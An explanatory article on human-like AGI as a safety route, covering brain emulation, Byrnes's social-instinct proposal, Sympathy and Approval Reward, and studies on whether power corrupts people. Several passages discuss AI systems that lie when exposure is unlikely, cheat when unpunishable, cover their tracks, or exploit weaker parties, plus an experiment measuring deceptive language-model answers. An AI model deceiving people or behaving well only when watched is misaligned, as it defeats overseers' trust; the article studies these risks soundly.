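# Human-like AGI as a route to safety, and the objection that powerful humans are not safe

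## What human-like AGI is and why it might be safe

Human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed route to safe advanced AI. An AGI is a system that can learn and do most things that humans can, in both new and familiar domains. Some researchers propose modeling it on the human brain, including whatever makes people care about one another, in the hope that it would share motives such as compassion and respect for norms. Critics answer that humans often abuse power, so a human-like machine with a great deal of power might not be safe. They add that the copied motives may be faulty from the start or change over time.

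The proposal responds to the difficulty of specifying what an AGI designed from scratch should want. Daniel Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that the designers would need both a general method for giving a machine goals and an explicit account of values such as fairness or happiness. Humans pick up such values without anybody writing them down. Because humans are also the clearest case of general intelligence, *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on the study of animal and human minds.

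### Innate drives and the reward function

An innate drive is a source of reward or displeasure that exists before any learning, such as hunger or the wish for company. A newborn knows nothing about restaurants, but eating when hungry feels good. Over the years, that repeated feeling and a growing understanding of the world produce an adult who will book a table a week ahead.

Engineers use something similar in reinforcement learning, where a program tries things, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself towards whatever scores well. The reward function does the scoring, and it shapes the goals the system develops. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, equates this function with the innate drives in humans. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes brain-like AGI as a form of "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement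 learning. Roughly, the system builds a model of the world, uses it to think up plans, and learns to judge those plans by the reward they are likely to bring. Programmers can write any reward function they like into its source code.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's picture of the brain more plainly. A learning subsystem starts more or less blank and learns from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals. This matters for safety because an engineer could copy the learning subsystem without the steering subsystem, and the resulting machine might be as clever as a person but have quite different goals. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), the opening post of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes says he expects such a system to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default. In his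 2026 notes, he plans for a scenario that begins with a working system that lies, cheats and covers its tracks with no concern for human welfare. Its programmers know about the problem but have no idea how to fix it.

### Four kinds of human-likeness

People apply the word "human-like" to at least four different things, and human motives come along with only some of them.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and running the result as software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the neurons, modellers would add what they know about how each type of neuron behaves, and a very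 large computer would run the resulting model. This would take extremely advanced technology but no new theory of the mind, because a good enough emulation would keep the original's beliefs, desires and personality, including any vices, whether or not anyone understood them. Bostrom expects cruder versions to arrive first, with minds that are only roughly human.

Neuromorphic AGI imitates the essential computations of the human brain without copying any one person's brain. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for brain-inspired computer chips, a separate subject.) Its designers would adopt some basic principles, such as learning from reward and processing perception in a hierarchy, and ignore most of the biological detail. This is close to Byrnes's "brain-like AGI", which covers any system that runs on similar algorithmic ingredients, even if its designers found them independently. Byrnes expects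 those designers to leave out whatever they can. Some people without a cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, hold down jobs and live independently, so an AGI could probably do without a counterpart to it. Designers could easily leave out the drives behind compassion too, unless a mind needs social drives to develop at all. A neuromorphic AGI would therefore have human motives only if somebody included them.

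The border between these two kinds is a little blurred, since a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between them, as Eth notes. Bostrom has suggested distinguishing them by motives, so that a machine counts as an emulation if it reproduces the values, or the full range of cognitive and evaluative tendencies, of a particular person or of a generic human being.

Social-instinct AGI is Byrnes's term for AGI with an edited version of the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling. It is neuromorphic AGI whose designers have worked on the reward function. They copy the drives, and the AGI's motives then have to develop from those drives through experience. Byrnes wants to include whatever lies behind compassion, helpfulness and norm-following, but would rather leave out teenage angst, bloodlust and the hunger for status. *Two paths forward*, a later post in the introductory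 series, presents this approach alongside a "controlled AGI" path, on which the designers think in specific terms about what the machine's goals should be. Byrnes also calls it a mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough, because in his view a kind upbringing works on drives that are already there.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are human-like in another way. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of text that people wrote, so their output resembles human writing, including its apologies and expressions of concern. *Position Paper* places them in a statistical tradition rather than a biological one. They copy human behaviour, because they are trained on what people said and not on the drives that led people to say it. Developers then train them further with rewards the developers choose. A model may still end up with something that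 works like a motive, perhaps even a kind one, but it will have formed by a different process, so knowledge of human drives is a poor guide to how stable it is. Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between the safety of large language models and the safety of brain-like AGI.

That does not make language models less safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safe motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they together produce safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually encounters where it could go rogue. An advocate of social-instinct AGI can accept this, because the proposal only requires human-like drives to be sufficient for safety, and other things could be sufficient too.

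### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for human-like AGI as a route to safety rests on four premises:

1. Engineers can build human-like social drives into a machine.
2. With suitable experience, such drives produce care for others.
3. That care persists when its holder is far more powerful than everyone else.
4. The motives survive imperfect copying, learning and modification.

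The argument assumes that a human-like AGI would have human social drives, that these drives would lead it to care about people, and that this care would survive gaining power and modifying itself. The support for these assumptions is uneven. Whole brain emulation would reproduce the drives with almost no extra work, which is a large part of its appeal, whereas building them into neuromorphic AGI requires further neuroscience research. There is plenty of evidence that social drives lead to care, since most people grow up caring about somebody, but those people had human bodies, lived among other humans and thought at human speed. The evidence on power is less encouraging, because humans have a long history of abusing it. No human has ever been able to copy or rewrite their own mind, so experience offers only loose analogies for self-modification.

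Byrnes argues that human-like AGI is at least a possible route to safety. If humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans cannot, no plan will help.

The second half of this argument is hard to fault. If humans built a safe machine of an entirely different design, that would itself be a case of humans doing something that led to a good future, so if humans cannot reach one by any means, nothing is lost by trying human-like AGI. The first half is weaker, because humans have achieved what they have in large numbers, with courts, rivals and fairly short lives, and a single powerful AGI might have none of that around it. "Sufficiently human-like" could be stretched to cover the surroundings as well, but then the argument becomes a case for a human-like world, and an engineer would learn little from it about the machine.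 What humans can do also differs from what they usually do, and people who turn out cruel have the same drives.

Byrnes grants much of this. He says that humans only sometimes end up with good motives, and that no one has yet solved the problem of what code would produce them. His argument still gives a reason to do the research, because there is one known kind of mind that cares about others at least some of the time, and researchers can study it.

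### How the proposal compares with other routes

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk in 2015 and were cautiously favourable towards human-like AGI. They counted it among the few ways of giving an AGI safe goals that had the most long-term promise. The other main one was value learning, in which the machine infers from evidence about people what they want or, in more ambitious versions, what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder. They judged value learning the most reliable option if anyone could make it work, and human-like design less reliable but possibly easier to build. This was because value learning requires a formal definition of what to learn, which may prove intractable, while a builder of human-like AGI can borrow mechanisms that already exist in the brain. They objected that small departures from the human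 design might produce values most people would reject, that a messy architecture makes values hard to preserve through upgrades, and that less human designs might win the competition. They also noted that humans abuse power, that minor brain injuries can change people greatly, and that a few people reason their way to welcoming human extinction. They still thought engineers could plausibly design out some of these human faults.

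Bostrom was much more pessimistic about neuromorphic AGI, which he ranked as more dangerous than either emulation or AGI designed from first principles. One of his reasons was that designers can copy what they don't understand. He compared this to an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably understands more than one who copies from a classmate. Designers who start from first principles have to understand their system and might even prove theorems about how it will behave, while those who borrow pieces from biology may get a working machine that they do not understand. Emulation has the same problem, but an emulation might inherit human motives, which a neuromorphic machine would lack by default. Bostrom's ranking describes what to expect on average, and he allowed that some from-scratch designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

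He was not enthusiastic about emulation either. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, reports his point that capturing a person's values might take higher fidelity than making an economically useful emulation. The brain data and models of neural circuits that emulation requires would also help anyone trying to build neuromorphic AGI, so a push for emulation could easily produce neuromorphic AGI first.

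Even after successfully developing emulation, the world would still face the dangerous transition to AGI designed from scratch, which Bostrom considers the more powerful technology ultimately. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when emulation arrives and p₂ is the chance when from-scratch AGI follows, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. If, for illustration, p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 20%, the total risk is 28%, and getting emulation first is worthwhile only if going straight to from-scratch AGI would carry a risk above 28%.

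Eth accepted that neuromorphic AGI is the least safe of the three but disagreed about the other two. He thought that emulation should come first, mainly because of its effect on p₂. People would probably choose to upload unusually intelligent and ethical humans, and these emulations could then work on the safety of from-scratch AGI while thinking perhaps a thousand times faster than biological humans. If they could not solve the problem, biological humans would be even less likely to. He also thought that emulation itself would be fairly safe, because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies, and none of the billions of human-level minds that already exist has taken over the world.

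That last point is hard to reconcile with the rest. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than everyone else is more than human-level, and its speed could make it dangerous as well as useful, depending on whether the emulation is good or bad. Eth also noticed a problem with selecting ethical people. If emulations became cheap labour, as the economist Robin Hanson has predicted, market forces would favour the profitable ones.

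Eth summed up the comparison in a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first, because more brain-like designs are messier and harder to align. It rises steeply when a design is very close to a real brain, because copying the brain also copies human values. The curve is based on reasoning, not measurements, but it explains how someone can favour emulation and still want to avoid a half-copied brain. For the same reason, Eth would speed up emulation only in ways that helped it more than they helped neuromorphic AGI. He suggested developing nanoscale neural probes, which record brain activity at a scale smaller than a cell and which he thought were nearly essential to emulation.

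Social-instinct AGI does not fit easily on this curve. In Eth's picture, a machine has human values once it copies the brain closely enough. Byrnes would build a machine that is only loosely brain-like, which puts it in the dip of the J, and deliberately add the missing motives. This partly answers Bostrom's complaint about copying without understanding, since Byrnes wants to know in detail how human social instincts work before deciding what a machine should have in their place. But it loses the main convenience of emulation, which is that nobody has to understand compassion in order to copy it.

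## How human social drives could be built into a machine

Anyone who adds human motives to a loosely brain-like machine needs to predict how it will act on them, and human psychology is the obvious guide. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) argue that if a machine thinks through the same essential computations as people do, facts about people are evidence about the machine, and ignoring them would be careless. AI safety researchers usually warn against such reasoning because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary AI to be proud or grateful, but Jilk, Herd and colleagues argue that this warning does not apply to neuromorphic AGI.

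Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that any AI will behave like a person, from anthropomorphic design, which means building a specific AI that shares important features with the human mind. Psychology is a reasonable guide to a machine built that way, but only for the features it shares with us. A machine that learned the way humans do but had drives unlike ours might form habits much as people do and still pursue completely different goals.

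*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Jilk and his co-authors answer the worry that neuromorphic AGI is less safe than an emulation by saying that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any type of AGI. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk later called this a "devil you know" strategy, because when certainty is unavailable, the approach people have the most experience with has an advantage. This is a fair reply to someone who insists on a proof, but it is weaker against a developer who offers a simpler machine and a lot of testing. People's long experience with one another also includes being fooled many times.

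### Drives come before concepts

Jilk and his co-authors describe basic drives as pre-conceptual and pre-linguistic. Byrnes has a similar view. In *Two subsystems*, another post in his introductory series, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain to the learning subsystem, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It holds a long list of specific instructions, such as to get goosebumps in the cold, or to reward the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it.

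The steering subsystem cannot directly use anything the learning subsystem has learned. It can react directly to a taste, but not to debt or popularity. Mice, for example, apparently have a crude detector in the brainstem for expanding dark shapes overhead, which often mean a bird of prey, and it is wired to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex might learn to recognise birds much better, but it learns from scratch, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. For similar reasons, Byrnes doubts that status could be an innate goal. It is too abstract for a genome to specify, so evolution must have used something cruder that eventually leads people to care about status. An engineer who wants to build a kind AGI has much the same problem, because no simple line of code can specify kindness.

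Jilk and his co-authors also suggest that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities. If they are right, the first premise is much easier to satisfy, because any working brain-like AGI would need some such drives. Byrnes thinks most social instincts are optional. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual instincts yet understand the world and language. But he thinks a brain-like AGI may need a built-in drive to pay attention to people, at least early in training, because curiosity alone might leave it studying cloud shapes forever. Human newborns seem to have such a drive to attend to faces and speech. Asterisk connects this attention to learning complex social skills, including deception.

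Sociopaths are good evidence that intelligence does not require compassion. They are weaker evidence that a mind could develop without social drives, because they have most of the human ones and usually grow up among people who talk to them. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* takes a position closer to Jilk's, that prosocial behaviour helped complex human cognition to develop, and includes simulations in which learning carried over from one prosocial behaviour to another. This suggests that helpful behaviours can support each other, but it does not show that a clever machine needs them. An interest in people is the social drive most likely to arise without being designed in, but it does not guarantee compassion, since con artists have it too.

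Many human drives also switch off when satisfied. Food, for example, is much less rewarding after a large meal. An AGI whose wish for company or praise worked like this would have less reason to pursue ever more of it. The protection is only partial, since an agent that wants one good meal a day might still go to great lengths to make sure nothing ever interrupts the supply. And an AGI's concern for people should not switch off after a few good deeds.

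### From reward to compassion and pride

Byrnes's candidates for copying are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good, and the displeasure of thinking that a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend, or someone one admires, feels good about oneself, with a matching displeasure at their disapproval. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he sketched a brain circuit that he thinks could produce both. Simplified, the process has four steps:

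1. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world, which comes to include other people and what they feel.
2. While someone is thinking about a friend, the steering subsystem detects that the thought concerns a person and picks up a signal of how that person feels.
3. It sends out reward if the feeling is pleasant and displeasure if it is unpleasant. If the friend's feeling is about the thinker, this is Approval Reward. Otherwise it is Sympathy Reward.
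4. The learning subsystem adjusts, so that thoughts and plans which tend to bring reward become attractive.

The last step turns a reflex into a value. Herd, Read and colleagues explain in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that whatever reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself, which is how people learn to pursue money. A child who finds it pleasant when her friends are happy may grow up wanting them to be happy, which is roughly what Byrnes means by compassion.

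The drive for approval works less directly. A child enjoys being liked, so she picks up habits that her friends and heroes approve of, including many of the local norms. Eventually she can imagine their reactions in their absence, and these imagined reactions also feel good or bad. Byrnes traces pride and self-image to them. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, so wanting approval is not always a way to manipulate others.

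Approval Reward does not explain where norms come from. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's 2025 post about it, objected that approval can keep a norm going but something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims could have started the norms against harm, but people also punish harmless offences such as bad fashion. Byrnes accepted the objection and proposed that social dynamics first arise from non-social causes. An AGI with Approval Reward would therefore tend to adopt the norms of whoever it admires, whether or not those norms are good.

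### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

Sympathy Reward scores feelings, but people want more than pleasant feelings. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, it produces an impersonal desire for more pleasure and less displeasure in the world. A powerful AGI with only that desire might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Its victims would protest, but years of bliss would easily outweigh their brief displeasure.

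Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to resist this. People would be appalled by the heroin plan, so an AGI that had absorbed their norms would be ashamed to carry it out. It would see itself as an agent that respects other people's wishes, including the wish to keep living an ordinary life.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a debate between an imagined pessimist and optimist about whether this would last. The pessimist worries that the desire for pleasure would slowly win. The AGI would never break the norms of the day, but would gradually shift them until people welcomed the drip. The optimist replies that an AGI with any foresight would notice what it was doing and object. The optimist adds that extremely strong Sympathy Reward would produce a ruthless pleasure-maximiser and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should do something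 useful without overriding everything else.

That last argument is less comforting than it sounds, because the useful range might be very narrow or might move as the AGI learned more. Byrnes concedes that nobody knows the right setting. But ordinary people care about others' happiness without drugging them, so a balance is possible at human levels of ability.

### A comforting lie

Suppose a woman asks an AGI whether her dog would have lived if she had taken it to the vet a day earlier. The AGI has read the vet's notes, and the answer is almost certainly yes. She can do nothing about it now, and she will probably never see the notes.

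Sympathy Reward favours lying and telling her no, because she would feel better tonight and probably next year as well, and the truth would have no practical use. Approval Reward gives the AGI a reason to lie, since she would be grateful for the comfort, but also a reason not to, since she would be angry if she found out and other people might think less of the AGI too.

Suppose, for illustration, that her relief and gratitude make the lie 9 points more rewarding than the truth, and that exposure would subtract 20 points. An AGI that only wants to seem honest multiplies those 20 points by the probability of exposure, p, and lies whenever 20p is less than 9, which means whenever the chance of exposure is below 45%. She will probably never see the notes, so it lies. A more capable AGI would find more occasions like this one, because it would be better at hiding its lies.

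If an AGI takes pride in being honest, deceiving her conflicts with its self-image, which lowers its reward by, say, 12 points whether or not anyone finds out. It therefore tells the truth even when p is zero. It can still be gentle, for example by mentioning that most owners would have waited too. But if the designers had turned Sympathy Reward up until the lie was worth 18 points, sympathy would outweigh pride and the AGI would lie out of kindness.

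A great deal depends on whether an AGI learns to be honest or to seem honest, and Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn. A learning system gets constant practice at predicting how it comes across, because that affects what the other person does next. He distinguishes two ways that pride can attach to a trait. In the "person-first" way, the AGI picks up whatever wins the approval of someone it admires. All of its successes will have involved approval, but not all will have involved honesty, so it may well learn to seek approval by lying and cheating.

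Byrnes prefers the "desire-first" way, which starts from something the AGI already enjoys. If it has an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things, it will be excited by people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and will come to admire them. Approval Reward then makes it proud to be like them, because it imagines their good opinion. He thinks his own scruples about lying come from this process.

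Introspection by one unusually scrupulous person is weak evidence, and many curious people lie. Byrnes says he is still hazy on parts of the mechanism, and he has his inner pessimist call the whole plan a "convoluted Rube Goldberg" affair. The plan does at least specify what an AGI would have to learn to be honest when nobody could check. It is also unclear whether such pride would last in an AGI with no equals.

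### Finding feelings in a learned model

All of this assumes that the reward function can detect when the AGI is thinking about somebody's feelings. But the AGI will learn its own concepts, so its programmers will not know in advance which part of the system will represent "she is disappointed." This is the same problem as the mouse's with birds, but a person's feelings are much subtler than a bird.

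Byrnes considers three solutions. The first is to copy biology and give the AGI human-like emotions. It would form concepts of its own feelings, and a mechanism like the brain's could use these to recognise feelings in others. The second is to let the AGI watch many people, for instance on YouTube, until it can predict their emotions. Programmers would then search its internals for the relevant concepts and label them. He tentatively leans towards this approach, although the labels may stop fitting as the AGI's understanding changes. The third is to write the emotional concepts by hand. He thinks this is barely coherent, because most of the work is connecting a concept such as disappointment to everything that might cause or express it. All three would benefit from a complete working model of human emotion, which does not exist.

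The AGI would also have to pay attention to people, so Byrnes would make that mildly rewarding. Watching videos could then exercise Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live people who react to the AGI, perhaps in ordinary conversation. The designers could choose whose approval counts by using software that recognises particular people.

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models so that their internal activity in response to text about themselves came closer to their activity in response to matching text about someone else. This method, called "self-other overlap", does not require searching for emotional concepts in the model. They hoped that a model which represents others much as it represents itself would deceive them less. In the main test, a would-be burglar wanted to know which room to go to, and an answer counted as deceptive if it sent him away from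 the valuable object. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100% to 2.7% in a 78-billion-parameter model called CalmeRys. These are large effects, but the "honest" answer helps a burglar, so it is poor evidence of compassion. The training may simply have made the models worse at distinguishing their own point of view from his.

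### Who counts as a person

Even if an AGI could detect feelings perfectly, it could still be wrong about whose feelings matter. Byrnes calls this the problem of the moral circle. The AGI might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

He thinks that humans start with innate detectors for other humans, which respond to things like faces, speech sounds, gait and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria. Their response to anything in between varies from person to person and can change. Somebody who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends have all started to care.

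Motivation also affects the boundary. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to think about a suffering person, which creates an incentive to stop seeing them as a person. *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's 2025 post, traces the effects of this reward from compassion to dehumanization. An AGI with the same drive could also learn to stop seeing suffering people as people.

Byrnes plans to build detectors for human faces and voices with ordinary machine learning and tune them to people specifically. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. Relying on this seems optimistic, since Byrnes himself says that people mostly want animals to do well when it requires no sacrifice. The detectors would also miss someone who only types to the AGI, but could respond to a cartoon character with a face and a voice. They would mainly be a starting point, and the AGI would have to learn to extend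 its concern to people it knows only through text.

The circuit also needs to sort people into friends and enemies, but a commenter on *Social drives 1* questioned whether humans work this way. People can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose, and can admire a rival they dislike. For an AGI, Byrnes suggests fixing the setting at "friend", though leaving out a major human emotion might disrupt the empathy the circuit depends on.

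### Why a good upbringing is not enough

Jilk would rear an AGI much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment. Byrnes illustrates how this can fail without the right drives with cases of people who raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with as much love and gentle discipline as they could, sometimes with terrible injuries as the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, pointed out that an AI that wants only to make paperclips would still want to make them after being raised by a loving family.

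A machine without human social drives might still learn to behave kindly because kindness serves its other goals. But it would then have a reason to stop as soon as something else served them better, and a machine that keeps learning after deployment will have many chances to discover such alternatives. Byrnes compares it to a grown-up child in a distant city, who keeps following their parents' rules only if those rules suit the life they now lead.

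The 2017 paper does not make this mistake. Byrnes describes its plan as reverse-engineering human social instincts, installing them, and only then raising the AGI in a family. He thinks the upbringing would probably work, though he doubts that a family is strictly necessary. Herd has since decided that the paper's general approach is not enough. Upbringing does matter once the drives are there. Children in different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and the neglected children of Romania's orphanages show how badly an upbringing can go. An AGI's early years could matter even more if it quickly took irreversible actions, or rewrote itself so that its early desires became permanent.

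Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggest that an AI could start with the mammalian part, such as attachment and playfulness, and refine its model of human values by studying literature, films and world events. This would give it a better first guess than starting from nothing. It would still need a reason to act on what it learned, since a sociopath can also know what people value without caring about it.

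Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed a more specific drive in August 2025. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that AI needs "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he did not know how to build such instincts. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her concern about agency seems justified, since mothers routinely overrule their babies for the babies' own good. Byrnes doubts that love needs separate treatment, because he thinks it works on much the same engineering principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If so, a maternal AGI would also need something like Approval Reward, so that it would care what people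 think of being looked after.

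## Whether human kindness survives great power

A baby cannot punish its mother, but most adults live among people who can hit back, sue, gossip or leave. Critics of human-like AGI suspect that a good deal of ordinary decency depends on this. Their objection to the third premise has three steps:

1. People treat each other well partly because others can retaliate against them or shame them.
2. An AGI far stronger than humanity would have nothing to fear from human retaliation or shame.
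3. Its human motives would therefore not be enough to keep it safe.

Whether the third premise holds depends largely on how much of human decency comes from fear of other people. If fear accounts for a tenth of it, an AGI could probably be decent without that fear, but if it accounts for nine tenths, the premise is false.

### Cooperation between unequals

Some researchers have hoped that intelligent machines would cooperate with people out of self-interest. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, discuss several versions of this idea, including the suggestion that game theory alone would push sufficiently intelligent minds towards altruism. They reply that a selfish player does better with "Machiavellian tit-for-tat", looking cooperative when that is useful and cheating when nobody can do anything about it. Ordinary tit-for-tat, where each player copies the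 other's last move, works only between players of similar strength. An AGI much stronger than humans might gain nothing by treating them well, and a group of equally strong AGIs could cooperate with one another while exploiting everybody else.

This is a good argument against relying on self-interest, but a social-instinct AGI is supposed to care about people for their own sake. The objection therefore requires evidence that human caring also weakens when one party can harm or ignore others who cannot effectively respond.

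The same question came up in the comments on Cameron Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), which proposes finding the brain mechanisms behind human social behaviour and building refined versions into an AGI. One commenter asked whether human values stay stable only because people evolved, and still live, among many others of roughly equal power. Berg replied that he had not yet thought much about this. Another commenter cited the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social behaviour may not be very stable as capability increases. A third mentioned how people treat animals that are not pets. This example is worrying because animals are the clearest case of beings at humanity's mercy. But people may treat them badly because they fall outside the moral circle, in which case power would be only part of the explanation.

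Berg's post does answer a related worry, that human values would become dangerous in a superintelligence. He points out that more intelligent people are no less helpful than others, so intelligence does not seem to erode kindness. But very intelligent people are about as easy to arrest as anyone else, so this is not evidence about whether power erodes it.

### Two kinds of restraint

The difference between fearing exposure and taking pride in honesty determined the outcome in the example of the comforting lie, and it also applies to cheating in general. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cheating and loses 100 if it gets caught. It may also suffer internally, for example by feeling ashamed of its conduct.

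| Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Internal cost | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 | Refrains |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cheats |
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 35 | Refrains |
| 1% | 1 | 15 | 16 | Refrains |
| 1% | 1 | 8 | 9 | Cheats |

If the chance of getting caught is 20%, an agent refrains whether or not it has an internal aversion to wrongdoing, so an observer can't tell if the aversion is there. If the chance falls to 1%, only an agent with the aversion still refrains. Most people spend their lives in something like the first situation, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with absolute power.

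An internal cost of 15 outweighs a gain of 10 but not a gain of 20, and power tends to increase what an agent can gain. In the last row of the table, the internal cost has also shrunk, from 15 to 8. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of restraint humans have, and partly about whether internal restraint stays as strong as power grows.

### Experiments on power

Sotala and Yampolskiy reasoned that if exploiting the weak is evolutionarily useful, people can be expected to do it when they get the chance, and they cited research suggesting that people do. The psychologist David Kipnis found in 1972 that people with power devalued those below them and saw them as objects to manipulate. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues found in 2008 that powerful people felt less distress and compassion at the suffering of others.

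Many experiments on power only ask people to imagine having it or to remember a time when they did. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, instead gave people real control over other people's money. In their first study, they randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and either three or four ways to divide the money. With one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 and cost the follower 60. The fourth option, when available, gave the leader an extra 150 and cost the followers 180. The estimated probability of a selfish choice was 39% for leaders with one follower and three options, about 60% for those with either three followers or four options, and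 78% for those with both.

Participants in the second study, which had 168 leaders, first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. In the second stage, 72 of them gained two extra followers, and in the third they gained a very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never acted selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was largest in leaders with high testosterone.

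The leaders were anonymous and the followers could do nothing to them, so the leaders who held back did not do it out of fear of retaliation. This is decent evidence that internal restraint exists. Discouragingly, many people lost it. Bendahan and colleagues model this with a psychological cost for every unit a leader takes beyond what the norm allows, and a leader breaks the norm when the gain per unit exceeds this cost. They assume the cost falls as power rises, as in the last row of the table above.

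These results have another possible explanation. A leader with three followers could gain the same 50 points by taking 20 from each instead of 60 from one, which may have felt less cruel. The fourth option also tripled the prize. In the second study, the estimated chance that a high-power leader would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and then to 39% with the larger prize. Some of what looks like corruption by power may therefore be ordinary temptation. That distinction matters for psychology, but it offers little reassurance about an AGI, which would have plenty of both power and temptation.

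Other studies suggest that power amplifies the values and thoughts people already have. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. People with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral was not very important to how they saw themselves, behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong moral identity behaved less selfishly. Power seemed to make those with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and the others less so. *Out of Control!?* (2015) cites an experiment in which powerful people behaved more antisocially when they thought of themselves as individuals than when they thought of themselves as members of a group. Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) found that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people trust.

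Moral identity resembles the pride that Byrnes wants an AGI to have, so the 2012 result is one of the more hopeful findings for his approach. It is hard to reconcile with the money game, in which honesty did not protect leaders. But the two studies measured different traits, and the 2012 study looked at people who felt powerful, while leaders in the money game controlled three people's pay.

### What the meta-analyses found

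*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest review of this research, covering 813 samples and 269,534 participants. It supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition. Most of power's indirect effect on behaviour comes from changes in emotion. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), a summary from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, adds that power amplifies the traits leaders already have. Acting with less inhibition can mean taking someone's money or jumping into a river to save them.

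Across 132 samples, Zhang and Wei (2023) found that unethical behaviour was more common among people with power and less common among people with status, which usually means the respect of others. Other people can withdraw respect, so this fits the idea that depending on others keeps people honest. However, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power promoted helpful acts more than status did when those acts did nothing for the helper's own status.

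The most relevant numbers for AGI come from *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. It found no significant overall effect of temporary power on helpful behaviour. But power increased helpfulness that other people could see by 0.75 standard deviations, across 10 effects, and reduced private helpfulness by 0.37, across 13. The interval around the second figure just includes zero.

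That is roughly what one would expect if powerful people cared about their reputation and cared less about others than they appeared to. But the finding is fragile, partly because visibility was unclear for 83 of the effects. Zhu and colleagues also list five of the 13 private effects as negative but give them confidence intervals that fit positive effects of the same size, so either the signs or the intervals must be wrong. If the intervals are right, the overall private effect would be much weaker or might disappear.

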